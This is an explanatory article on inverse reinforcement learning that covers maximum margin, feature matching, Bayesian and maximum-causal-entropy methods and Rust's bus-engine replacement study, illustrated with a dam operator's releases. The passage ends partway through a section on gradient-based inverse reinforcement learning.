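# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering an expert's goals from decisions and using them to design rewards

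## What problem does inverse reinforcement learning solve?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a goal from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns, largely by trial and error, to collect as much of a specified reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts instead with a record of someone's decisions and a model of how the world responds to them, and searches for a reward, a numerical statement of the goal, that would make those decisions sensible.

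Ng and Russell set out the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), but other fields had already studied similar problems. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to inverse optimal control, which goes back to Kalman's 1964 work on linear systems, and to dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that independently arrived at much the same mathematics. Rust contributed a founding paper on dynamic discrete choice in 1987.

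The operator of a dam at the outlet of a lake has to keep a town on the shore from flooding and supply water to farms downstream in late summer, when the rivers run low. The best way to supply the farms is to store the spring snowmelt in the lake, but this makes a flood more likely if a storm comes. Everyone in the valley knows both objectives, but nobody has written down how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The operator makes this tradeoff every morning by choosing how much water to release, and on some lakes, such as Como in northern Italy, records of these choices cover more than sixty years.

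### The dam as a Markov decision process

Researchers state the question precisely by describing the operator's work as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions that consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The *state* is what the operator knows each morning that is relevant to what happens next: the lake level, the date, yesterday's inflow and the farms' current demand. The *action* is the volume to release that day. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible state tomorrow, given today's state and action. For a lake, this is mostly arithmetic, since tomorrow's storage equals today's storage plus inflow minus release. The uncertainty comes from the inflow, because nobody knows how much it will rain overnight.

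"Markov" refers to the assumption that the past affects tomorrow only through today's state. If mountain snow affects the inflow in June, the modeler has to include the snowpack in the state. Otherwise, an operator who reacts sensibly to a heavy winter will seem to act arbitrarily.

The *reward function* defines the operator's goal by assigning a number to each action in each state. It might subtract points for a flooded square and for every cubic metre of water the farms are short. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. A reward that arrives *t* days from now is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>. With γ at 0.99 per day, the reward for a full irrigation canal sixty days ahead keeps about 55% of its value, so storing water in June can be worthwhile. With γ at 0.9, it keeps less than 0.2%, and there is hardly any reason to store water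 for August.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, in mid-June, with the lake one metre above its reference level and demand normal, a dam's policy might assign probability 0.9 to the standard release and 0.1 to a larger one. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as one year of lake levels and releases. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory. The *expert* is the person or system that made the recorded decisions, whether or not those decisions were good. An operator is an expert who runs a real system such as a dam or a bus fleet.

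### The forward and the inverse problem

Write *J*(π, *R*) for the return that policy π collects on average under reward function *R*:

$$J(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>* are the state and action on day *t*, and the average runs over everything left to chance, which on the lake means the weather and any randomness in the policy. The forward problem, the one that reinforcement learning addresses, takes *R* as given and asks for a policy that does best:

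$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, R)$$

The difficulty is that a good release today depends on what the operator will do with the water tomorrow. Bellman's equation, the standard tool for such problems, deals with this by giving every state a value *V*(*s*), the best average return obtainable from that state onwards:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right]$$

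*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the transition probability from today's state to tomorrow's. The best release maximizes the bracket, which is the sum of today's reward and the discounted value of the lake it leaves behind. An operator who leaves the farms slightly short of water in May could still be choosing the best release, because the value of the water saved can make up for the lower reward today.

In the inverse problem the reward function is missing and the expert's policy, π<sub>E</sub>, takes its place among the givens. The task is to find a reward function under which no other policy would have done better:

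$$\text{find } R \text{ such that } \pi_E \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, R)$$

This condition does not identify a unique reward. Even a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because all policies then tie. The expert's whole policy is also usually unavailable. A dam archive, for example, records what the operator did only in the states that occurred, so it has nothing on a level the lake never reached. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives two algorithms for a fully known policy and a third for the more realistic case of a finite set of trajectories.

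Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes, as Rawat and Rust stress, that people choose so as to maximise an expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will do. Analysts usually simplify by assuming that those beliefs match the true transition probabilities. An operator who overestimates the chance of autumn storms will keep the lake low, and an analyst who assumes the operator's forecast is accurate will read the low lake as a sign of a strong dislike of floods. When the goal is known, researchers can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players in which the reward is known (win the game or lose it), so the analyst can use the choice of serve to infer what the server believes about the chances of each option.

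### Weights and what they trade

Searching over all conceivable reward functions is hopeless without some structure, and the most common structure is a weighted sum. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert's reward is a linear combination of known features. A *feature* is a measurable quantity that the expert may care about, and its *weight* is the importance it receives:

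$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + w_2\phi_2(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

For the dam, φ<sub>1</sub> could be a flood penalty and φ<sub>2</sub> a penalty for water the farms did not get. The reward is linear in the features, but the features can be nonlinear. For example, if damage jumps once the lake passes the level of the town square, the flood penalty can jump there too.

This form suits an operator whose objectives are known, because everything unknown now sits in the weights. It also simplifies the return. The weights are constants, so they come out of both the sum over days and the average over weather:

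$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \psi_i(\pi), \qquad \psi_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi_i(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The quantities ψ<sub>*i*</sub> are the policy's *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average. They depend on how the operator behaves and how the lake responds, not on anyone's priorities. The priorities are the weights used to add up these totals.

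A made-up example with three release policies shows how much we can learn from this. Both features are penalties, so values closer to zero are better, and the two weights add up to 1.

| Policy | Flood total | Shortfall total | Return, flood weight 0.2 | Return, flood weight 0.5 | Return, flood weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lake low | −2 | −10 | −8.4 | −6.0 | **−3.6** |
| Keep it at a middle level | −4 | −5 | −4.8 | **−4.5** | −4.2 |
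| Keep it full | −12 | −2 | **−4.0** | −7.0 | −10.0 |

Each policy is the best of the three for some range of weights: the full lake when floods weigh less than about 0.27, the low lake when they weigh more than about 0.71, and the middle level in between. The table can also be used in reverse, to infer the weights from an operator's choice. An operator who keeps to the middle level has declined to remove 2 more units of flooding in exchange for 5 more units of shortfall, and has also declined to save the farms 3 units of shortfall by accepting 8 more units of flooding. To this operator, a unit of flooding is therefore as bad as between 0.375 and 2.5 units of shortfall, though the operator may never have thought about it in those terms. The range is wide because there are only three policies to compare, and a finer choice of policies would narrow it.

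The weights depend on the units of the features, because they describe how the operator trades a unit of one feature against a unit of another. If we measure the shortfall in thousands of cubic metres instead of millions, its weight must be a thousand times smaller to describe the same operator. By itself, a weight of 0.8 on floods is therefore no evidence that the operator cares four times as much about the town as about the farms.

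Feature expectations also let us state the inverse problem without mentioning optimality directly. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under any weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) therefore describes the task as finding weights whose best policy matches the expert's feature expectations.

### Copying the operator instead

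Behavioural cloning is a more direct way to learn from the archive. It treats each recorded day as an example and trains a model to predict the operator's release from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning. It needs no transition probabilities or reward, and it does not assume that the operator was maximising anything. If the aim is a program that does roughly what the operator would have done, on the same lake with the same farms, cloning may well be enough, and it is usually much easier than inverse reinforcement learning.

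The clone has no account of what the releases are for. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) contrasts asking how an expert solves a task with asking why the expert acts that way. The difference matters in practice when circumstances change. Suppose engineers enlarge the outlet so that the lake can drain twice as fast before a storm. It is now safe to store more water in June, but a model trained on the old releases will keep recommending those releases. Someone who has the operator's weights can put the new transition probabilities into Bellman's equation and compute a new policy for the same priorities.

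Economists have long relied on this argument. Denmark has taxed new cars very heavily for many years, and the rate has varied little, so a statistical summary of Danish car purchases gives almost no guidance on what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences behind the purchases and then simulated the car market under other tax rates. They tested a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax, a combination that appeared in no record of past behaviour. In the simulations, it left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

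However, the advantage depends on how close the recovered reward is to the true one, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that demonstrations from a single fixed environment leave part of the reward undetermined. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the robotics literature, does not judge either approach better in general. It suggests asking whether the reward or the policy gives a more compact description of the desired behaviour. For a four-legged robot choosing where to put its feet, the survey favours the reward, because a learned preference among footholds carries over to new terrain.

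The dam example shows how much more compact a reward can be than a policy. If we divide the lake level into 100 steps and the recent inflow into 20, and track the day of the year, there are 730,000 states, and the policy needs an entry for each. A reward with two features needs only two weights. This comparison somewhat overstates the reward's advantage, because someone must first choose the features, and deriving 730,000 decisions from two weights also relies heavily on the transition probabilities. Ng and Russell had this compactness in mind when they wrote, in a passage that Rawat and Rust quote, that the reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior".

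### Two reasons for wanting the reward

Ng and Russell gave two motives for the inverse problem, one of which is scientific. Reinforcement learning may model how animals and people learn, but the model is incomplete without a reward, and what reward an animal or person actually has is a question of fact. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. A forager plausibly weighs nectar against distance and danger, and a biologist who assumes those weights is assuming much of what they are trying to find out.

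The other motive is to build agents that perform well at a task. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and people often cannot supply one. The reward for chess is easy to specify, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust contrast chess with household jobs for a robot, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody has an obvious formula. Abbeel and Ng observe that although plenty of people can drive, it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one desirable thing against another.

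Showing good decisions is easier than writing a reward function for them because a demonstration requires only one acceptable choice in the situation at hand. A reward function requires exchange rates among quantities with no common unit, and those rates have to produce sensible results even in situations the writer never imagined. The dam operator can look at the lake and the forecast and decide how much water to release. If asked how many hectares of dry maize would justify one more centimetre of water in the town square, the same operator might have no answer, or might give one that is inconsistent with years of releases.

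Ramachandran and Amir (2007) divide the uses a little differently. Sometimes the aim is to learn the reward itself, as when studying a person's preferences, and sometimes the reward is a step towards learning a policy from an expert. A water authority might want a controller that runs the dam at night, or it might only want to see what trade-off its operator has been making, so that the town and the farmers can debate it openly.

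Expert demonstrations can also be hard to collect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with a method meant to need as few of them as possible. The dam is a favourable case because the operator had to release water every day anyway and the archive already exists.

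## How is a goal computed from recorded decisions?

Many different weights would usually make the same releases optimal, even when the analyst has the dam archive and a model of the lake. Every method therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. The main rules were developed in sequence, each fixing a fault in an earlier one. The methods described here need a model of the environment, meaning known or estimated transition probabilities, while others need only recorded transitions.

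### Maximum margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell choose the reward under which the expert's observed policy outperforms every other policy, and outperforms the next-best policy by as much as possible. This makes the search a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

The three made-up release policies illustrate the rule. The operator kept the lake at a middle level. If floods have weight *w* and shortfall has weight 1 − *w*, the middle level beats the low lake by 5 − 7*w* and the full lake by 11*w* − 3. Raising *w* shrinks the first margin and widens the second, so the smaller margin is largest where the two are equal, at a flood weight of about 0.44. Both margins are then about 1.9, and a unit of flooding counts as much as 0.8 units of shortfall. The operator's choice is equally consistent with any value from 0.375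 to 2.5 units, and only the rule favours 0.8.

A more serious fault is that the method assumes no other policy beats the expert's. If the operator's record came to −7 on floods and −6 on shortfall, the middle policy, at −4 and −5, would be better on both, and no weights that treat floods and shortages as bad could make the operator the best. The only rewards consistent with the operator being unbeaten would be zero everywhere or would treat floods and shortages as good. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and co-authors made this objection in 2010. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the chosen features inevitably leave out some of what the expert cared about.

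### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng drop the requirement that the expert be the best. They look for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, and they show that this is enough to perform about as well as the expert. If the weights, taken as a vector, have length at most 1, and the two sets of feature expectations lie within a distance ε of each other, then

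$$|J(\pi_E,R)-J(\pi,R)| = |w\cdot(\psi(\pi_E)-\psi(\pi))| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(\pi_E)-\psi(\pi)\| \le \epsilon$$

This holds for every such set of weights, including the expert's true ones, so the analyst never needs to know which weights are true.

Their algorithm also avoids comparing the expert with every possible policy, since a real lake has an astronomical number of them. Instead, it builds a list of policies one at a time. In the dam example, it might start with the low lake. It then finds the weights under which the operator beats that policy by the most, which are −0.37 for floods and 0.93 for shortfall. The negative weight absurdly treats floods as good, because the algorithm has so far compared the operator only with the low lake, which produces less flooding. The best policy under these weights is the full lake, so the algorithm adds it to the list. The weights that now best separate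 the operator from both policies are 0.62 for floods and 0.78 for shortfall. The best policy under these weights is the middle level, which matches the operator exactly, so the algorithm stops.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm always stops. The number of rounds and the number of demonstrations that suffice depend on the number of features, not the number of states. They also state that the algorithm may not recover the true reward. In a driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided other cars and a "nasty" one that hit as many as possible. The algorithm then ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection. For the nasty style, the demonstration had a collision score of 0.117 and the learned driver scored 0.133. For the nice style, the scores were 0 and 0.0001. The weights mostly made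 sense too, with collisions weighted negatively for the nice style and positively for the nasty one. Still, there was no true reward to compare the result against, and a person chose the final policy, so the test shows successful imitation but gives little evidence about whether the weights were right.

Feature matching copies an expert's failings as well as their strengths. Many policies also share the same feature totals, and matching alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. For example, the algorithm can match the operator's totals of −7 and −6 exactly, on average, by tossing a coin once at the start and then keeping the lake either low or full forever. This is a strange way to manage a lake, and the operator probably did nothing like it.

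### Bayesian inference and the softmax model

A different repair is to stop asking for a single reward. In the method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, the analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible reward function before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probability of each reward *R* given the recorded decisions *D*:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

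The factor *P*(*D* | *R*) requires a statement of how likely the expert is to take each action if *R* is the goal. An expert who always chose the best action would give most rewards a probability of zero after a single slip. Ramachandran and Amir instead used the softmax choice model, in which better actions are more likely and every action is possible:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

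*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the *action value*, the average return from taking action *a* today and acting well afterwards. It is the quantity inside the brackets of Bellman's equation. The number σ sets how random the expert's choices are. The expert almost always takes the best action when σ is close to zero, and chooses almost uniformly at random when σ is very large. Analysts often set σ to 1, which amounts to choosing the unit of reward.

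On mornings when the lake is high, say the operator releases water 80% of the time and holds it 20% of the time. To keep the example simple, releasing serves only flood safety and holding serves only supply. Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves the difference in value:

$$Q(\text{release}) - Q(\text{hold}) = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.386$$

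Under the model, the flood safety gained by releasing is worth 1.386 units more to this operator than the water saved by holding. The difference would be zero for an operator who released on half the mornings and 4.6 for one who released on 99% of them. The calculation gives only the difference, because values of 1.386 for releasing and 0 for holding fit the record exactly as well as 11.386 and 10.

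The posterior also shows how strongly the data support an estimate. If the 80% comes from ten high-lake mornings, a standard approximation puts the difference between about −0.2 and 2.9, so the operator might prefer to hold. With a hundred mornings, the range narrows to between 0.9 and 1.9. A maximum-margin method would return only a single number in each case.

Ramachandran and Amir also showed, as Rawat and Rust explain, that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin method amounts to picking the single most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. An analyst who uses this method therefore makes an assumption about the reward without having to state it, and the Bayesian version makes that assumption explicit.

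The price is computing time. Ramachandran and Amir explored the posterior by sampling. Their program tries one reward after another, and it has to solve the planning problem again for each. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by working backwards. Finding action values from a reward means solving Bellman's equation, but finding the reward from action values takes one step:

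$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Bajgar and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the mean and spread of each action value and the correlations between them, then compute the distribution of rewards from these estimates. Earlier Bayesian methods mostly handled finite problems or ones with a few continuous dimensions. This method learns from the raw pixels of Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian method had done. It is fast because it assumes the uncertainty is bell-shaped, which may not be true. It also learns its uncertainty only at states for which it has data, so they recommend adding transitions that the expert did not produce. For the dam, these would have to include lake levels that the operator never allowed.

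In the Bayesian model, the operator picks the second-best action on some mornings, but the model computes action values as if the operator would choose perfectly from tomorrow onwards. An operator who knew about these lapses would plan for them, for instance by keeping the lake a little further from the town square.

### Maximum causal entropy

Maximum causal entropy removes this inconsistency, and it also settles which of the many policies with the right feature totals to choose. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of the field at that time. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a choice is:

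$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

An even split between releasing and holding has an entropy of 0.69, the 80/20 split has 0.50, and a certain choice has zero. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that when several probability distributions fit what we know, we should use the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond what we know. Here, this principle selects the most random policy whose feature expectations equal the expert's. It rules out the operator who tosses a coin once and then follows a fixed plan, because a far more random policy also matches the expert's feature expectations.

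*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the idea, using the entropy of whole trajectories. This works when the outcome of each action is certain. On a lake, though, rain makes trajectories partly unpredictable, so maximizing their entropy favours actions whose results depend more on the weather. The 2010 version by Ziebart and co-authors counts only the randomness in the operator's choices, which is what "causal" refers to.

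The solution to this problem is again a softmax policy, with a changed definition of value. For a reward that adds up weighted features, the action values and state values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

Substituting the first formula into the second gives the *soft Bellman equation*. It replaces the best action's value in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth combination of all the action values, so tomorrow's values already allow for an operator who does not always take the best action. On the high-lake morning, with action values of 1.386 and 0 and σ equal to 1, the ordinary value is 1.386 and the soft value is 1.609. As σ shrinks to zero, the two equations become the same.

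What makes the method practical is the simple form of its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that the recorded decisions become more probable. For each feature *i* it is the expert's total minus the model's:

$$\frac{\partial \log L(w)}{\partial w_i} = \psi_i(\text{expert}) - \psi_i(\pi_w)$$

*L*(*w*) is the probability of the recorded actions under weights *w*, and π<sub>*w*</sub> is the softmax policy for those weights. If the operator's records show less flooding than the model's policy produces, the weight on avoiding floods goes up. When all the totals agree the gradient is zero, and the weights that make the data most probable turn out to be the ones that solve the entropy problem. The whole computation is a loop:

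1. Start with any weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for these weights, which gives the softmax policy.
3. Run that policy forward through the transition probabilities and add up the features it collects.
4. Subtract these totals from the expert's and move each weight a small step in the direction of the difference.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop once the totals match.

For the high-lake morning, we can follow the loop by hand if we ignore the effect on later days. Let one feature count releases and the other count holds, so the operator averages 0.8 and 0.2 per morning. With both weights at zero, the model releases half the time, and the gradient is 0.3 for releasing and −0.3 for holding. A step of twice the gradient gives weights of 0.6 and −0.6, and the model now releases 77% of the time. The next step takes the weights to about 0.66 and −0.66, and the release rate to 79%. The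 weights settle at 0.693 and −0.693, whose difference is the 1.386 found before. Starting with both weights at 1 would have led to 1.693 and 0.307, which have the same difference and give the same release rate, so the negative weight does not mean that the operator dislikes supplying water.

Ordinary and soft values can give the same routes different probabilities. Suppose a driver can take a bridge that leads to one route or a street that later splits into three, and all four routes are equally good. A softmax model with ordinary values gives the bridge and the street equal chances, so the bridge route gets a probability of 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/6. Rawat and Rust call this label bias: routes with fewer branches get higher probabilities even though they are no better. With soft values, the street is worth more because it leads to more options, and all four routes get 1/4. This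 is an improvement if the three street routes really differ, but if they are one road with three lanes, it exaggerates the street's appeal.

Route choice was also the first large application. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, used more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The reward depended on a road's properties, such as its type and number of lanes, rather than on which road it was, so the model could apply to streets a driver had never used. The researchers tested it on three predictions: the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a trip in progress. For the third, they used the model in reverse, inferring the destination from the driver's turns so far, which are more likely for some destinations than for others.

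### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) had already applied almost the same equations to the decisions of one man, Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. When a part failed on a bus with few miles on its engine, Zurcher would replace the part. On a bus with many miles, other parts were likely to fail soon, so installing a rebuilt engine could make sense. Waiting saved money but risked a breakdown with passengers on board.

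Zurcher supplied monthly mileage readings and maintenance diaries for 162 buses, from December 1974 to May 1985. The main analysis covers the 104 newest, with 8,156 monthly decisions to keep or replace an engine. Only 60 of these were replacements. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, *x*, which Rust divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. The action values are

$$Q(x,\text{keep}) = -c(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x], \qquad Q(x,\text{replace}) = -RC - c(0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid 0]$$

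Here *c*(*x*) is the monthly cost of running an engine with *x* miles on it, *RC* is the cost of a replacement, and *x′* is next month's mileage. Replacing an engine sets the mileage back to zero. The running cost includes the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. No ledger records that loss, so it has to be inferred from Zurcher's decisions.

Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300, but if only mileage mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. Rust therefore gave each option an extra cost or benefit based on things Zurcher could see and the researcher could not, such as a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly or a shop with no free service bay. With a convenient assumption about how these unobserved costs and benefits vary, the probability of replacing an engine takes the softmax form.

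Rust estimated the costs with an algorithm he called nested fixed point. An outer loop picks a replacement cost and a rate at which running costs rise with mileage. For each pair of values, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation to find the probability of replacement at every mileage. The outer loop then computes the probability of Zurcher's actual decisions under those values and adjusts them to raise that probability. On an IBM personal computer, solving the inner problem took about a minute, and one full evaluation with about 16,000 monthly observations took four minutes. Ziebart and co-authors later used essentially the same loop.

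The estimates are in units set by the size of the unobserved costs. They can be converted into dollars using Zurcher's figure for the average cost of a rebuilt engine on the newer buses, $9,499. On those buses, Zurcher acted as if monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, so an engine with 300,000 miles on it would cost $225 a month more than a fresh one. For the buses bought in 1975, the increase was $1.70 per 5,000 miles. This difference explains why Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier, even though each replacement cost roughly 25% more.

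Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. He compared a model with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 with a "myopic" model with a factor of zero, in which Zurcher would replace an engine only when this month's running cost justified it. The forward-looking model fitted better. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the analysis 36 years later with independent software and found a rounding error in the original code. The code rounded mileage up instead of down, which put the distance driven in the wrong category in months when Zurcher replaced an engine. Correcting the error hardly changed the estimated costs or the test result. The table gives the p-values, the probability that the forward-looking model would fit better by at least this much if Zurcher had been myopic.

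| Buses | p-value in Rust | p-value in Ferrall |
|---|---|---|
| Newer (bought 1979–1983) | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Bought in 1975 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| All together | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

The arithmetic is therefore correct, but the evidence against myopia is weaker than the last row suggests. A separate test in the original study strongly rejected treating the two groups of buses as alike, and within each group the evidence is modest. It also depends on the assumption that running costs rise in a straight line with mileage. When Rust allowed a more flexible curve, the myopic model fitted all the buses together slightly better than the forward-looking one. He acknowledged that without some prior knowledge of the costs, no amount of data on decisions can reveal the discount factor.

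The strongest argument against the myopic model is that it implies absurdly high running costs for a bus that is still on the road. By the same conversion into dollars, a myopic Zurcher would have to believe that monthly running costs on the newer buses rose by about $126 for every 5,000 miles. An engine with 300,000 miles on it would then cost about $7,500 a month more to run than a fresh one. Zurcher's own account is also evidence against the model. When asked which of several estimated curves best described his replacement decisions, he chose ones that level off at a 7% or 8% chance of replacement per month after 350,000 miles, whereas the myopic curve keeps rising and is above 20% at 450,000 miles.

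The model's assumption about unobserved costs is harder to defend. It requires these costs to be unrelated from one month to the next once we know the mileage, which rules out a bus with a persistently bad engine. The data contradict this for the newer buses (p = 0.004) but not clearly for those bought in 1975 (p = 0.15).

Whether a model assumes Zurcher looked ahead affects its predictions. The price of a replacement engine, like the Danish car tax, had barely changed, so Rust used the estimated costs to simulate demand at other prices. The two models' predictions match at the price Zurcher paid, but the myopic model predicts many more replacements if engines become cheap and far fewer if they become expensive.

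### Two readings of the same randomness

Rawat and Rust trace the overlap between dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning to a shared difficulty. In theory there is almost always a single best action in each state, but real people do different things in what looks like the same state. Any probabilistic method has to explain this variation, or the first unexpected choice refutes it. Economists added factors that the decision-maker sees and the observer does not. If these factors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the probability that an action is best has exactly the softmax form. Normally distributed factors would be just as natural, but they give no such formula and need far more computation. Machine-learning researchers instead derived the softmax policy from the entropy principle. In 2024 Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues derived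 it again from unobserved factors, apparently without knowing that economists had already done so.

The two accounts also agree numerically, because the term that machine-learning researchers add to the reward to keep choices random equals the average unobserved advantage in the economists' account. In the high-lake example with σ equal to 1, economists would say that the operator holds the water on 20% of mornings because something outside the records favours it, perhaps a phone call about canoeists downstream. The unobserved advantage of holding on those mornings averages −log 0.2, or 1.609. On the other 80% of mornings, the unobserved advantage of releasing averages −log 0.8, or 0.223. Weighted by how often each choice happens, the average is 0.50, which is the entropy of the 80/20 policy.

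Taken literally, the entropy version implies that the operator values randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust doubt that people do, and a dam operator seems unlikely to. Ramachandran and Amir's model gives a third reading, in which the less common choices are mistakes.

The difference between these readings matters if someone wants to replace the operator with a controller that always releases water when the lake is high. The operator holds on 20% of high-lake mornings. If those holds are mistakes, each loses 1.386, and the controller gains an average of 0.28 per high-lake morning. If they are responses to things the operator knew but the archive does not contain, the controller loses an average of 0.22 per high-lake morning by ignoring them. The records are identical in both cases, so an analyst needs more information to tell which case applies, such as the operator's reasons for keeping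 the gates shut on particular days. Mistakes that always favor the same action are even harder to identify, because the softmax model represents them as preferences.

### The cost of solving the problem again and again

All these loops must solve a planning problem for each new set of weights, which limits the size of problem they can handle. Without shortcuts, the number of operations needed to solve the soft Bellman equation the standard way grows with the cube of the number of states. That is under a million operations for Zurcher's 90 mileage steps, but about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> for a lake with 730,000 states, and the loop may need to repeat the calculation hundreds of times.

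Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid this in 1993. Their method estimates from the archive how often the expert takes each action in each state, and uses these frequencies in place of the policy that the inner loop would otherwise compute. Rawat and Rust explain that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst solves only one system of equations per feature and one more for the unobserved factors, all before the search for weights begins. For a dam with two features, that makes three systems. The method relies on good estimates of the frequencies, but an archive may contain only a few mornings with the lake at a given level. Aguirregabiria and Mira later reduced this problem by using the first estimate of the weights to improve the frequencies, then repeating the process.

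In a 2026 paper, Oğuz and Bray rewrote the Bellman equation to eliminate the inner loop, and they report estimates up to a thousand times faster than before. Their method also allows the reward to be a neural network instead of a weighted sum. An analyst studying a dam could use a more realistic state that includes snowpack and soil moisture, and could rerun the analysis under different assumptions about what the operator knew.

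## Can it be done from old records alone, without a simulator?

An analyst who knows the transition probabilities can calculate what a different policy would have led to, but a dam's archive contains only what one operator did and what happened next. Nobody would be allowed to keep a lake full all summer to see how often the town floods, and a model of the lake may not exist or may be too crude to trust. Inflow is the hard part to model because it depends on rain and snowmelt across a whole mountain catchment. Researchers call this setting *batch* or *offline* because the set of records is fixed, and *model-free* because the transition probabilities are missing.

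The archive rarely contains enough data to estimate those probabilities directly. Suppose the state consists of the lake level, yesterday's inflow, today's demand and the last two releases. If we divide each into 20 steps, there are 3.2 million states, while sixty years of records cover about 22,000 mornings. Coarser steps would distort the results. Analysts can instead assume a formula for how the state changes from day to day. But Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, warn that the estimated preferences may depend on the many choices such a formula involves, such as the distribution of the random shocks.

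### Small changes to the operator's policy

Pirotta and Restelli's gradient inverse reinforcement learning (GIRL), published in 2016, avoids the problem by using only policies very close to the operator's own. If the operator's policy is the best one under their true weights, changing it slightly cannot increase the return, so the slope of the return at that policy must be zero. The archive contains information about slopes because the operator's releases vary somewhat under similar conditions.

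The analyst begins with behavioural cloning, fitting a policy with adjustable parameters θ. For the dam, the policy could be a bell curve of possible releases around an average that depends on lake level, inflow and demand, and θ would hold the coefficients of that average. The best-fitting θ makes the recorded releases most probable:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_{j,t} \mid s_{j,t})$$

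Here *j* numbers the trajectories, for example one per year, and *t* numbers the days. The next step is to estimate how each feature total would change if the parameters changed slightly:

$$\widehat{\nabla_\theta \psi_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\left(\sum_{l=0}^{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{j,l}\mid s_{j,l})\right)\gamma^t \phi_i(s_{j,t},a_{j,t})$$

The inner sum stops at day *t* because later releases cannot affect that day's flood. The formula contains no transition probabilities because they do not depend on θ. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the operator's choice probabilities and the lake's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which only the choice terms change with θ.

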